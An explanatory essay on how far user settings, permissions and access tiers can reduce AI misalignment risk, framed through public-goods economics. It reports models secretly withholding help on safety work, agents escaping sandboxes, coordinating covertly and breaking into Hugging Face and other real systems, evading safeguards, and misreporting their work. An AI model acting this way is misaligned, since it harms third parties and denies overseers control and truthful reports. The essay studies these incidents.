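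The effect of the instruction fits this explanation. An overcautious model would hold back more when told to be careful, whereas a model sabotaging safety research to protect itself would have no obvious reason to. OpenAI's analysis of Astra's written reasoning also supports it. The gap was still 5 points after the researchers excluded the runs in which Astra openly refused, and 4.7 points after they also excluded those in which it wrote down a decision to withhold help. It fell to 0.75 points only when they excluded every run in which Astra expressed even a brief ethical doubt. They found no evidence that Astra was hiding its abilities in order to influence decisions about its release, or obstructing safety research as a strategy.

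The doubt Astra expressed in some runs may not have caused the poor results, because those runs may also have had harder or more suspicious-looking tasks. OpenAI also says it cannot rule out motives that Astra never wrote down, since Astra can control its written reasoning.

Overcaution of this kind still counts as misalignment, because neither OpenAI nor its users intended it. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, argues in the same newsletter that an aligned model would have told the user that it did not want to help. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon agrees that the behaviour is a misalignment but thinks the drive behind it is not very malicious. The motive matters more for predicting what Astra will do next. If it is uneasy about tasks that look dangerous, the problem should be limited to those tasks, and a user might avoid it by explaining the purpose of the work. If it were protecting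 itself or later models, it could also hold back on work that looks harmless, and explaining the purpose might make matters worse.

In everyday use, Astra rarely wrote in its reasoning that it would withhold help without telling the user. In records of OpenAI employees' own requests, it did so in 0.25% of requests about safety and alignment and 0.11% of requests about capabilities. OpenAI says the first figure may be a lower bound, because in the controlled tests Astra usually did less work without recording any decision to do so.

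### The same setting on different models

A setting that works well on one model can do little on another. In OpenAI's computer-use test, for example, researchers repeated the comparison of Sol and Astra with Auto-review, a safeguard that can block an action before the model takes it.

| Rate of misbehaviour | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Without Auto-review | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| With Auto-review | 4.3% | 1.8% |

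The auto-review safeguard removed about four fifths of Sol's failures but only about a quarter of Astra's. Perhaps Astra's training had already eliminated the failures that are easy to recognise, leaving those a reviewer also tends to miss. Even with the safeguard, Sol misbehaved more often than Astra did without it.

The effects of personas vary even more. A persona is a character that the system prompt tells the model to adopt. It can change the model's sycophancy, which is its tendency to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave 13 openly available models personas that were more or less agreeable. In Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, agreeable personas produced much more sycophancy than disagreeable ones. The effect was far weaker in Granite 3.3 2B and GPT-OSS 20B, and in some models it was absent or reversed. The models' baseline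 sycophancy rates ranged from 12% to 100%. A May 2026 study of the "alignment floor" found that personas changed sycophancy little in one model but moved it from 5% to 50% in another.

Whether a personality setting is harmless depends on the model underneath. If Ana and Ben share a model that barely responds to personas, it will be about equally honest with both, whatever personas they choose. With a more responsive model, Ben's choice of a warm and supportive assistant could make it agree with him in half the cases where it should not. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* suggests adding a reminder to the persona to put accuracy first, or choosing a different model when honest criticism matters.

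The 13 models are small, with between 0.6 and 20 billion weights, and sycophancy is a much milder fault than resisting correction. A model's response to personas therefore doesn't show how it would behave when the stakes are high. The results do show that how much settings change behaviour depends on the model, since the same kinds of persona affected some models much more than others.

### Two failures in 2025

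In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users then had, and people soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed plainly bad ideas. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem, and then restored the previous version of the model. It suspected that the behaviour came from a combination of training changes, including a new reward for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up.

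In July, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to the software around the model, which had restored outdated instructions for about 16 hours. These included not being afraid to offend people and reflecting the tone of the posts Grok was answering, some of which were extremist. xAI removed the instructions and said the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

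In both cases the company blamed whatever it had recently changed. That is a sensible way to find a fault, but it doesn't show how much the unchanged part, whether weights or prompt, contributed. GPT-4o's flattery came from new weights, and a few sentences in the prompt still reduced it. Grok's outburst followed new instructions, but the experiments with personas make it quite plausible that another model given the same instructions would have refused to go along with the extremists. xAI also had an interest in blaming a few lines of text, which are much easier to replace than a model.

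The companies wrote the GPT-4o patch and the Grok instructions, and each applied to everyone using the service, so neither was a personal setting. Grok's failure shows that bad instructions can make a model behave badly for many people at once, which is a reason to be careful about who writes the shared prompt. It is not evidence that a user could have protected herself by writing a better prompt. The GPT-4o case is slight evidence that users can protect themselves this way, because if OpenAI's added instructions reduced the flattery, similar instructions from a user would probably have helped too.

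### The main lever

OpenAI controls its models' training, system prompt, filters and monitoring, so its view of which matters most is informative. Astra's system card, as quoted by Transformer, calls the model's underlying alignment "the main lever for avoiding misalignment harm" and describes monitoring as an additional layer of protection. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also names model alignment as the primary lever. OpenAI tested Astra without the surrounding safeguards when assessing how it answers harmful requests, to make sure that the model's own behaviour was good enough.

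The company seems to have acted on this view a few weeks later. On September 28, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor and had sometimes acted without the user's permission. Financial Express quoted Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and accurately reporting what it had done. OpenAI planned to investigate the causes and do more reinforcement learning before developing later models on the same basis.

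The developer could have released the model with stricter instructions instead. AISI's results suggest that these would have reduced the problem, perhaps considerably. But whoever wrote the instructions would have had to anticipate the ways the model might exceed its authority. And when a model misreports what it has done, the user lacks the information needed to notice that the instructions have failed.

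In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post in Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. If a model detects tests more often, a similar score is weaker evidence of how it behaves outside them, and neither Ana nor Ben has a setting that would make up for that weaker evidence.

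## Permissions, access tiers and the developer's own use

Ana may not need to know how a model would behave in every situation if she can limit what it can affect. An assistant that can only draft messages for her to read can't empty her bank account, even if it would given the chance. This is the strongest objection to the claim that settings cannot change the risk, because Ana can make her own use safer even though she and Ben share the same weights.

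### Disposition, opportunity and number of uses

Let d be the probability that the model tries to do something harmful during a task without anyone having asked for it. Let o be the probability that such an attempt does serious damage, and N the number of tasks. The three factors stand for disposition, opportunity and number of uses. If the tasks are independent of one another, the expected number of damaging incidents is N · d · o, and the probability of at least one is

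1 − (1 − d · o)^N

Suppose d, the chance that the model attempts something harmful on a given task, is one in 1,000, and Ana and Ben each give the model 1,000 tasks a year. Ben's assistant controls his e-mail, code and bank account, so half of its harmful attempts do serious damage. Ana's assistant only writes drafts, and she misses the problem in one of every 200 harmful drafts. Ben then has a 39% chance of at least one incident in a year, and Ana has a 0.5% chance, although d is the same for both.

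| Setting | Factor it mainly changes |
|---|---|
| System prompt, activation steering, adapter | Disposition (d) |
| Guided decoding, output filter | Opportunity (o) |
| Tools, permissions, approval before each action | Opportunity (o) |
| How much work the user gives the model | Number of uses (N) |

The factors are not fully separate, because a permission only limits a model that respects it or cannot get round it. In one evaluation, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra never tried to get round a refusal from the Auto-review safeguard, even when researchers had made the safeguard easy to evade and the task was impossible otherwise. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 0.29% of cases. Software outside the model can enforce a permission even if the model doesn't respect it, but a model that is good at finding software flaws may find one there. New weights can therefore raise o for Ana even if she has changed none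 of her settings.

### The same model for different users

Only the provider can grant some permissions. OpenAI, for example, limits access to Astra's cybersecurity skills, which people can use to repair software or attack it. The version for ordinary users reviews code and writes fixes but refuses more advanced work, such as demonstrating that a flaw can be exploited. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes stricter refusals for accounts that the company considers higher risk, and wider access for security professionals through a programme called Daybreak. Daybreak has two tiers, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*.

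| User | Access |
|---|---|
| Account that OpenAI considers higher risk | Astra, refusing a broader range of security requests |
| Ordinary user | Astra, refusing advanced security requests |
| Daybreak Blue | General-purpose models such as Astra, with looser limits for defensive work |
| Daybreak Red | Models trained specially for security research, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber |

The first three kinds of user seem to share the same weights under different safeguards. Daybreak Red users get GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI made by training Sol further, partly so that it would refuse less often. Like an adapter, this further training gives some users a model whose dispositions differ from everyone else's.

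OpenAI tightened this arrangement when it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its engine, the new model took control of the target in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI made the default refusals stricter and acknowledged that this makes the new model less useful than its predecessor for some legitimate security work. According to the system card, as quoted by thezvi, the version with fewer refusals is available only to a smaller group that OpenAI has separately approved for Daybreak Red. Their approval covers only a particular field and use, and monitoring continues.

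### What vetting can and cannot find out

Access tiers make sense as a defense against misuse because the dangerous intention belongs to the user. A provider can check who applicants are, where they work and what they have done. If one applicant in 10,000 wants to attack a hospital, and vetting turns away 99% of those applicants, about one approved user in a million will have that aim. The provider can also watch what approved users do and withdraw their access.

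In misalignment the intention is the model's, so a background check on the user reveals almost nothing about it. Suppose a hospital's security team gets approval and asks the model to look for flaws in the hospital's own network. The team is honest and skilled, so the chance of misuse is tiny. But the probability that the model goes on to break into a supplier's network depends on its weights, the team's instructions and the task, and vetting the team does not change it. The model may even have more opportunity to do this when working for the team than for an ordinary user, because some of the filters that would block an attack are off.

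Vetting can help with misalignment indirectly. It reduces the number of people who use the model with looser limits, and it lets the provider require them to run it on isolated systems with proper supervision. An experienced security team is also more likely than a less experienced user to notice when the model has gone too far. But these benefits come from what the users do, not from their good intentions.

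*Path to Astra* describes separate defenses against malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model itself. OpenAI uses refusals, filters and account restrictions to counter malicious users. To prevent unauthorized actions, it relies first on alignment training and then on monitoring that can stop a task. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, it may ask the user to review the action before continuing, so a careful user can still affect the outcome. OpenAI released a new model for vetted security teams in November, and its *GPT‑6 Cyber* described the model as "trained to stay within authorized scope", so the company evidently did not think that choosing trustworthy users was enough.

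OpenAI also notes that the model's own actions can pose a danger during development as well as after release. During development there are no customers, and so no customer settings.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. In many of the training exercises, it had given the agents no internet access and no way to communicate with one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found ways to get online and to communicate, and began leaving messages for each other in a shared store of software. On July 4 their activity caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which erased the messages, and restarted its cybersecurity tests.

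The tests had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may have had no solution. Agents running mainly on one of the research models re-established their message board and went looking for answers elsewhere. They broke into an application that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and then into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They got into Hugging Face with the help of login credentials that some of its users had accidentally exposed online, then ran their own commands on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data.

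Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had attacked it. OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19, and the next day the company realized that its agents were responsible. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its products or its customers' data. So the incident harmed organizations that had chosen no settings for an OpenAI model, rather than the people who had. Some of Hugging Face's staff may well have used ChatGPT, but their settings had no bearing on agents that OpenAI was running for itself.

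The damage fell far short of a catastrophe, and the agents seem to have been trying mainly to get test answers. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, July 2026). Much of what is publicly known about the earlier months comes from OpenAI alone. It asked two outside research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate only the period from July 7 to July 13, according to a later Fortune article (2026).

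### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. That is about one run in 23,500, so a tester who did only 1,000 runs would probably have seen none. The earliest incident happened in April, about three months before anyone noticed.

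In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, the network was a simulation without internet access. But internet access was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that helped run the tests.

One of the three victims had the same name as a fictional target. Claude took login credentials from it and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. The second was a security company that Claude did not know existed. Claude had published harmful software on a public site, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one that the company used to check new software automatically. The third was a business that a research model found after scanning about 9,000 possible targets. Anthropic managed to reach two of the victims, and neither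 had noticed the intrusion.

As at OpenAI, all this happened in Anthropic's own testing, without the filters and monitoring that protect released products. No setting available to Anthropic's customers or the victims could have prevented it, although better security on the victims' systems might have kept Claude out.

### Was the environment to blame?

Anthropic considers its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Considerable evidence supports this view. The instructions were false and set no limits on where Claude could look, and realistic-looking targets are normal in such exercises. Anthropic thinks that clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet altogether. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, makes a similar point about such incidents in general. "You ask an AI system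 to hack, and it hacks," she told Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. She worries that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions that made the harm possible.

The environment also mattered at OpenAI. In one of the company's evaluations, a model's rate of breaking into surrounding systems could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the system prompt and software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. This is a larger effect than that of any other setting described so far, and it is evidence against the view that prompts are superficial. But OpenAI designed the evaluation after the attack, with hindsight, so the same prompt may not work as well against a failure that nobody has yet seen.

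But a faulty environment does not explain why the models behaved differently once they had evidence that their targets were real. In all four runs against the company with the unlucky name, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognized that the system was real but never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then talked itself into believing it was still in a simulation. The research model stopped its attack when it concluded its target was real. Anthropic warns that these were three separate incidents and not a controlled comparison, so the difference between the models is suggestive at most.

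Stokel-Walker also describes an AISI test that comes closer to a comparison. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters, and some of its instructions contained mistakes. In 122 runs with seven models, it found 19 actions outside the intended scope. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, Sol took two, and the other five models took none. In the worst case, Mythos 5 invented online identities and pressured a real software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer rejected it. Some agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended. With so few runs per model, some of the differences between models may be due to chance, but a permissive environment alone can't explain them.

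OpenAI's agents are even harder to excuse, because the company had tried to contain them. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that OpenAI's agents tried to evade their limits, whereas Anthropic's could not tell that they had left the exercise. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote in their reasoning that their actions were probably unauthorized, but continued anyway. OpenAI also found that unauthorized communication and attempts to cheat had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, which suggests that the weights are the source of the behavior.

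Agents with the same weights did not all behave alike. Some read the message board, judged that the others were doing something wrong and left. Another hesitated to run unauthorized commands on Hugging Face's systems until a second agent posted "GO", which it took as permission. The weights made all these reactions possible, and what each agent had read helped determine which one occurred.

The risk depends on both the environment and the weights. In the product N · d · o, the result is zero if any factor is zero. A properly sealed network would have prevented Anthropic's breaches whatever Claude was disposed to do, and a model that always stopped at the first sign of a real target would have done much less damage on an open network. There are reasons not to rely on the environment alone. Hobbhahn, of Apollo Research, argues that the behaviour may be hard to train away, because several developers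 have now seen something similar even though preventing it is worth billions of dollars to them. More capable models will also find more of the gaps that people leave.

It makes little difference to Ana whether the weights or the test environments were at fault, because OpenAI and Anthropic trained the weights and, with their testing partners, set up the environments. Blaming the environments weakens the idea that the danger lies in the weights alone, but it doesn't give customers any control over that danger.

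### Limits on the developer

A developer's own use of a model can also affect customers later, through the weights of future models. OpenAI classifies GPT-6.2 Astra as its first publicly released model with a "High" capability for AI self-improvement, meaning it can contribute substantially to building other AI systems. The passages thezvi quotes from the system card describe how a misaligned model doing research inside the company might alter test results, produce unsuitable training data or mislead researchers about their experiments. Such work could look ordinary and do no immediate harm, but still weaken the safety measures for later models. If it did, the harm would reach Ana and Ben through the next model's weights, whatever permissions they had given the current model.

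Since July, OpenAI has restricted itself in ways that affect all three factors. It paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, which lowered the number of uses. It expanded the training that teaches models to stop when a task is impossible, to change their dispositions. It also isolated its test systems more strictly and began monitoring more of its own work, which reduces opportunity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it needs, according to The Next Web.

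On September 20, an agent in training got around a restriction meant to keep it offline and contacted a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The response was much faster than in July, when OpenAI's alert came eight days after its agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers, but the incident showed that the new barriers were not secure. OpenAI then halted training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. Before expanding its internal use of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI also built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them, according to Infobae.

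Cutting off internet access is a permission of the same kind as Ana's, but it applies to far more of the danger. If we give the developer's own work the number 0 and each customer a number from 1 upwards, the expected number of incidents from one company's models is

N₀ · d₀ · o₀ + N₁ · d₁ · o₁ + N₂ · d₂ · o₂ + …

Adding the terms like this ignores the possibility that agents help one another, as they did in July, so the true total could be higher. Ana can bring her own term close to zero by limiting her assistant to writing drafts. The company can lower every term by retraining the model or improving the safeguards that all customers share, and nobody else can lower the first term directly. If OpenAI had kept its cybersecurity tests switched off after the outage of July 4, its agents would probably never have reached Hugging Face.

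## Why one person cannot choose their own exposure

Ana can nearly eliminate the danger from her own assistant by only letting it write drafts. Whether this makes her safer depends on who is harmed when someone else's assistant, or a developer's own test, goes badly wrong.

### Public goods and public bads

In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson described a kind of good that people enjoy in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* quotes his definition, that "each individual's consumption of such a good leads to no subtractions" from anyone else's. Economists now call this property non-rivalry. The light from a lighthouse is non-rival because it is as bright for ten ships as for one, while bread is rival because Ben can't eat a slice that Ana has eaten.

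Textbooks add the condition of non-excludability, meaning that nobody can keep others from using the good. Richard Musgrave first combined the two conditions in 1969, as Desmarais-Tremblay shows in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, though textbooks usually credit Samuelson with the whole definition. A stable climate meets both conditions. A satellite network is non-rival, but its owner can shut out people who don't pay. It is hard to keep people from fishing in the open ocean, but the fish run out.

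James Buchanan's book on public goods expresses the difference in two formulas, which appear in *Which Goods Should Be Public*, published online by Econlib. If X is the total amount of a good and x₁, x₂ and so on are the amounts that each person gets, then

private good: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

public good: X = x₁ = x₂ = … = xₙ

People divide a private good among themselves, but each person gets the whole of a public good. The same distinction applies to harms. Another chapter of the book, *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, allows the enjoyment of a public good to be "positive or negative". Economists call the negative kind a public bad, and the usual example is air pollution.

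Strict loss of control, which is permanent and maximally severe, meets both conditions. Human extinction is non-rival because Ben's death would not reduce the danger to Ana. Toxic waste, by contrast, is rival because a truckload dumped in one valley can't be dumped in the next. A good is excludable if a seller can shut people out, so the equivalent test for a harm is whether people can shut themselves out. Ana can delete her account and throw away her computer, but she would still live on the same planet as everybody else's AI systems. Bounded loss of control, which does great damage without being permanent, is a looser fit for the pure definition, which Buchanan himself calls "highly restrictive".

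With bad advice, unlike misalignment, each user can choose a level of risk and bears the result. If Ana and Ben each ask their assistants 100 questions about tax, and the model gets one answer in 1,000 wrong in a way that would lead to a fine, each has a 9.5% chance of a fine. If Ana then chooses a setting that makes the model check official sources, and this cuts the error rate tenfold, her chance falls to 1% while Ben's stays at 9.5%.

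### Contribution and exposure

Let cᵢ be user i's contribution, the probability that their use of AI sets off a global catastrophe. As before, it depends on disposition, opportunity and number of uses. Restricting permissions can lower it a great deal, because a model without tools has fewer opportunities to act directly. However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people may still base important decisions on what the model writes.

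The world escapes only if nobody's use sets off the catastrophe. If the contributions are independent, the probability of that is (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)…(1 − cₙ), so the probability of a catastrophe is

R = 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)…(1 − cₙ)

If the catastrophe harms everyone, each person's exposure is R, including Ana's, Ben's and that of a farmer who has never used a computer. Ana's settings affect only one factor in the formula. If she reduces her contribution from c to zero, R falls by c multiplied by the probability that nobody else causes the catastrophe.

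How much anyone's caution achieves depends on the size of the contributions and whether they have a common cause. The table uses invented figures for a million users. In the independent cases, each user starts with a contribution of 0.00000001 (one in 100 million). In the common-cause cases, the shared weights have a 5% probability of being badly misaligned. If they are, each user's contribution is 0.0001 (one in 10,000), and otherwise it is zero.

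| Case | What users do | Sum of contributions | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Nobody changes anything | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| Independent | Half cut their contribution tenfold | 0.0055 | 0.55% |
| Common cause | Nobody changes anything | 100 if misaligned | 5.0% |
| Common cause | Half cut their contribution tenfold | 55 if misaligned | 5.0% |
| Common cause | Everyone cuts tenfold | 10 if misaligned | 5.0% |
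| Common cause | Everyone cuts a hundredfold | 1 if misaligned | 3.2% |
| Common cause | 99% drop to zero | 1 if misaligned | 3.2% |

In the independent case, R is about 1% if nobody changes anything. If Ana alone reduces her contribution to zero, R falls by about 0.00000001, or one millionth of the total, so her exposure is almost unchanged.

If half of the users cut their contributions tenfold, R falls by nearly half, to about 0.55%. Ben benefits as much as Ana, even though he did nothing. Cautious settings can therefore reduce exposure when enough people adopt them, which would be a good reason for a provider to make them the default.

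The common-cause cases differ because a probability cannot exceed one. If the weights are badly misaligned, a million contributions of 0.0001 add up to an average of 100 users triggering a catastrophe, when one is enough. The chance of escaping is then e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If half of the users cut their contributions tenfold, the average falls from 100 triggers to 55, and the catastrophe is still practically certain. R stays at 5% because almost all of the uncertainty is about the weights, and no user's caution changes the probability that training went wrong.

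If the contributions were independent, the same tenfold cut by half the users would lower a starting risk of 5% to about 2.8%. With the common cause, a developer who halved the chance of misaligned weights would lower R to 2.5%, even if every user remained as careless as before.

Settings could still help when users share a misaligned model. If everyone's settings cut the contributions a thousandfold, R would fall below 0.5%. The hundredfold reduction OpenAI measured with the ordinary ChatGPT setup suggests such large effects are possible, at least for known failures. But nearly everybody would have to take part. If 99% of users stopped using the model, the remaining 10,000 would still keep R at 3.2%.

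Besides a common cause, this result requires contributions large enough to sum to well over one, and nobody knows whether they would be. If misaligned weights gave each user a contribution of only one in 10 million, the sum would be 0.1 and R would be about 0.5%. The same cut by half the users would then lower R to about 0.27%.

The formula includes only customers, although the incidents of 2026 began in developers' own tests. If the developer's use contributed another 0.5% in the independent case, R would start at about 1.5% and could not fall below 0.5% whatever the customers did. The formula also assumes that each catastrophe has a single trigger. If many copies of a model had to act together, a few cautious users might matter more or less than the formula implies, depending on how many copies the plan needed. Finally, the common-cause cases assume that everyone uses the same weights,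 but people use several models, which may or may not fail together.

### What caution is worth to one user

Suppose Ana values her own life at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use. In the independent case, cutting her contribution to zero improves her chance of survival by one in 100 million, which is worth ten cents to her. If she would pay more than ten cents to avoid the inconvenience of the cautious settings, she has no self-interested reason to use them, even though she thinks the danger is serious.

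Her caution is worth the same ten cents to each of about 8 billion other people, or $800 million in all. A contribution of one in 100 million to the death of 8 billion people amounts to 80 expected deaths. If Ana cares about others, she therefore has a strong reason to be careful, though her original reason was to make herself safer. These numbers depend entirely on the one-in-100-million contribution, which is invented. In the common-cause case, even the altruistic reason nearly disappears, because if the weights are misaligned, other users will almost certainly set off the catastrophe without her.

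Musgrave described the general problem in 1939. When many people pay for a shared service, he wrote, one person gains by paying less because the total hardly changes, but if everyone reasons this way, the service shrinks. Desmarais-Tremblay considers this the first clear account in English of what economists now call free riding. He adds that Musgrave thought both selfish and unselfish motives drive political action. On that view, Ana might well accept the inconvenience, and so might many others.

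In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply similar reasoning to companies and governments. A company pays for its own safety work, but others benefit without paying, so each company has a reason to do less than would be best for everyone. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that developers keep the profits from advanced models but don't consider the cost of a possible catastrophe when deciding what to release.

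Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that fear for their own lives may not restrain the people who run these companies. Tan models a race between two developers in which the first to deploy a very powerful system wins nearly everything. In a simplified version, let V be the value of winning, S the much smaller value of coming second, p the probability that the system is catastrophically misaligned, and D the loss each developer would then suffer. A developer that deploys first can expect V − pD. If it waits, its rival deploys, and it can expect S − pD. The difference is V − S, which does not depend on D, so a worse catastrophe gives neither developer a stronger reason to wait.

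The result depends on the danger being the same whoever deploys. If waiting would lower the probability of disaster from p to q, the difference becomes V − S − (p − q)D, and a large enough D would favour waiting. Tan also discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which both sides can choose restraint before a race begins, and cooperation can be stable if the expected harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. So shared danger can deter, but it deters least when each side believes that its own restraint would change nothing. A single user is nearly always in that position. Tan suggests making the developer that deploys an unsafe system legally liable, because a cost that falls only on that developer doesn't cancel out.

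Calling AI safety a global public good has some drawbacks, which Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and countries that could do most about it may feel less responsible. Some of what produces safety, such as computing power and skilled researchers, is also rival and excludable, and governments may keep safety techniques secret because the same techniques make models more capable. These drawbacks concern how to provide safety and don't make its benefit any easier to divide between Ana and Ben.

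### How likely do experts think it is?

The 5% chance of misaligned weights was invented, and there is no reliable figure to replace it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts that gives an idea of current opinion. The survey used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, including AI systems pursuing goals in conflict with human ones, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm.

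For that risk, the average probability of a catastrophe within five years was 9% if governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to prevent it, and about 17% if they carried on as before.

Neither figure estimates R. A catastrophe in the survey could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which most people would survive and barely notice. Only experts who claimed knowledge of the subject rated it, at most 125 of the 272, and people who specialize in a danger may worry about it more than others do. Saeri and colleagues say that the averages summarize beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. Forecasters in earlier tournaments put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but with a far stricter threshold, such as 800 million deaths. The survey ended eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face,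 so some experts may have changed their minds.

The experts' considerable disagreement is not visible in the survey averages. They differed most over how likely the worst outcomes are, and still disagreed after three rounds of reading one another's reasons. One expert argued that harm comes from human values imprinted on a model rather than from the model's own goals. Another expected that by 2030 models would complete software tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, and thought that undetected misalignment could then quite likely lead to catastrophe.

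A third expert doubted that the next five years would bring a single superintelligent system that is either aligned or catastrophically misaligned. The expert thought it more likely that a growing number of narrower systems would each optimize its own goal, and that many smaller misalignments would do economic and social damage. If that is right, the risk looks more like a sum of independent contributions than the result of a common cause, and careful users can reduce it together. It would look more like the common-cause case if many of those systems ran on the same weights and failed in the same way.

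Ana and Ben have the same exposure even though they disagree about R. Ana may believe that R is 17% and Ben that it is 0.1%, but R has only one value, so at least one of them is wrong. Ben may feel safer because of his belief, just as a passenger who thinks turbulence is harmless has a more pleasant flight than a nervous passenger on the same plane.

The experts gave governments and developers of general-purpose models the most responsibility for dealing with the 24 risks, although they considered users and the public the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues conclude that users cannot stop the worst outcomes themselves, because they would act too late or have too little effect. The survey did not ask which measures would work, so this conclusion is an interpretation rather than a result, but it fits the arithmetic above.

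### Different prices for the same safety

Even if Ana and Ben must have the same level of safety, perhaps they can pay different amounts for it. Several European economists proposed this before Samuelson, who traced his own theory to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers. The best-known version comes from the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl, who treated taxes as voluntary payments for public services, with each person paying according to how much they value the service.

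Suppose Ana and Ben are the only two people in the world and R is 1%. Each unit of safety research costs $60 and lowers R by a tenth of a percentage point. The qth unit is worth 100 − 10q dollars to Ana and 20 − 2q dollars to Ben, who thinks the danger is exaggerated. Each unit is therefore worth less to them than the one before.

If Ana and Ben split the cost equally, at $30 a unit each, Ana wants seven units and Ben wants none, since even the first is worth only $18 to him. Lindahl's solution is to charge Ana $50 a unit and Ben $10. The fifth unit is worth exactly $50 to her and $10 to him, so both now want five units. Ana pays $250 and Ben pays $50, which covers the $300 cost.

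Under Lindahl prices, Ana and Ben no longer disagree about quantity, but both end up with a risk of 0.5%. Ana pays five times as much as Ben and is no safer than he is. She would have preferred 0.3% at the equal price, but she can't buy that for herself without also buying it for him. Lindahl prices differ from person to person because the level of risk can't, whereas in an ordinary market everyone faces the same price for bread and chooses how much to buy.

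The arrangement also depends on honest answers. If Ben claims that safety is worth nothing to him, Ana has to pay the full $60 and buys only four units, which leaves R at 0.6% for both. Ben gains from the lie because he pays nothing for four units he values at $60 in total, whereas under the honest arrangement he paid $50 for safety worth $70 to him. Samuelson pointed out this incentive to give false signals, and Musgrave thought it unrealistic to rely on voluntary payment at all. Liars would be especially hard to catch with AI risk, because many well-informed people sincerely doubt the danger. Someone who is sincere but mistaken would pay a low price and face the same risk as everyone else.

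### Direct and social alignment

Personalized alignment promises each person an AI system that shares their values. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) explains why this would not be enough even if it worked. The paper calls a system directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whatever it does to other people, and socially aligned if its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The two differ because of externalities, which are harms or benefits to people who had no part in the decision.

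Two of their examples show how each can fail. Ted wants his software for screening job applications to be fair, so he leaves out the applicants' race. The software picks up race from names, addresses and schools, and discriminates anyway. This is a failure of direct alignment, since Ted did not get what he wanted. Mark builds a system that recommends posts to keep people on a social network. It does what he wants, but it also harms other people by making politics much more polarized, and Mark leaves it running.

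A catastrophic loss of control would be a failure of both kinds, because neither Ben nor Ana wants it. The externality arises earlier, when Ben decides how much risk to run. His assistant may serve him perfectly for years while adding one in 100 million to everybody's risk, and if he weighs only his own share of that risk, the convenience is worth it to him. If a million people make the same sensible choice, the total risk reaches 1%, which none of them would have chosen.

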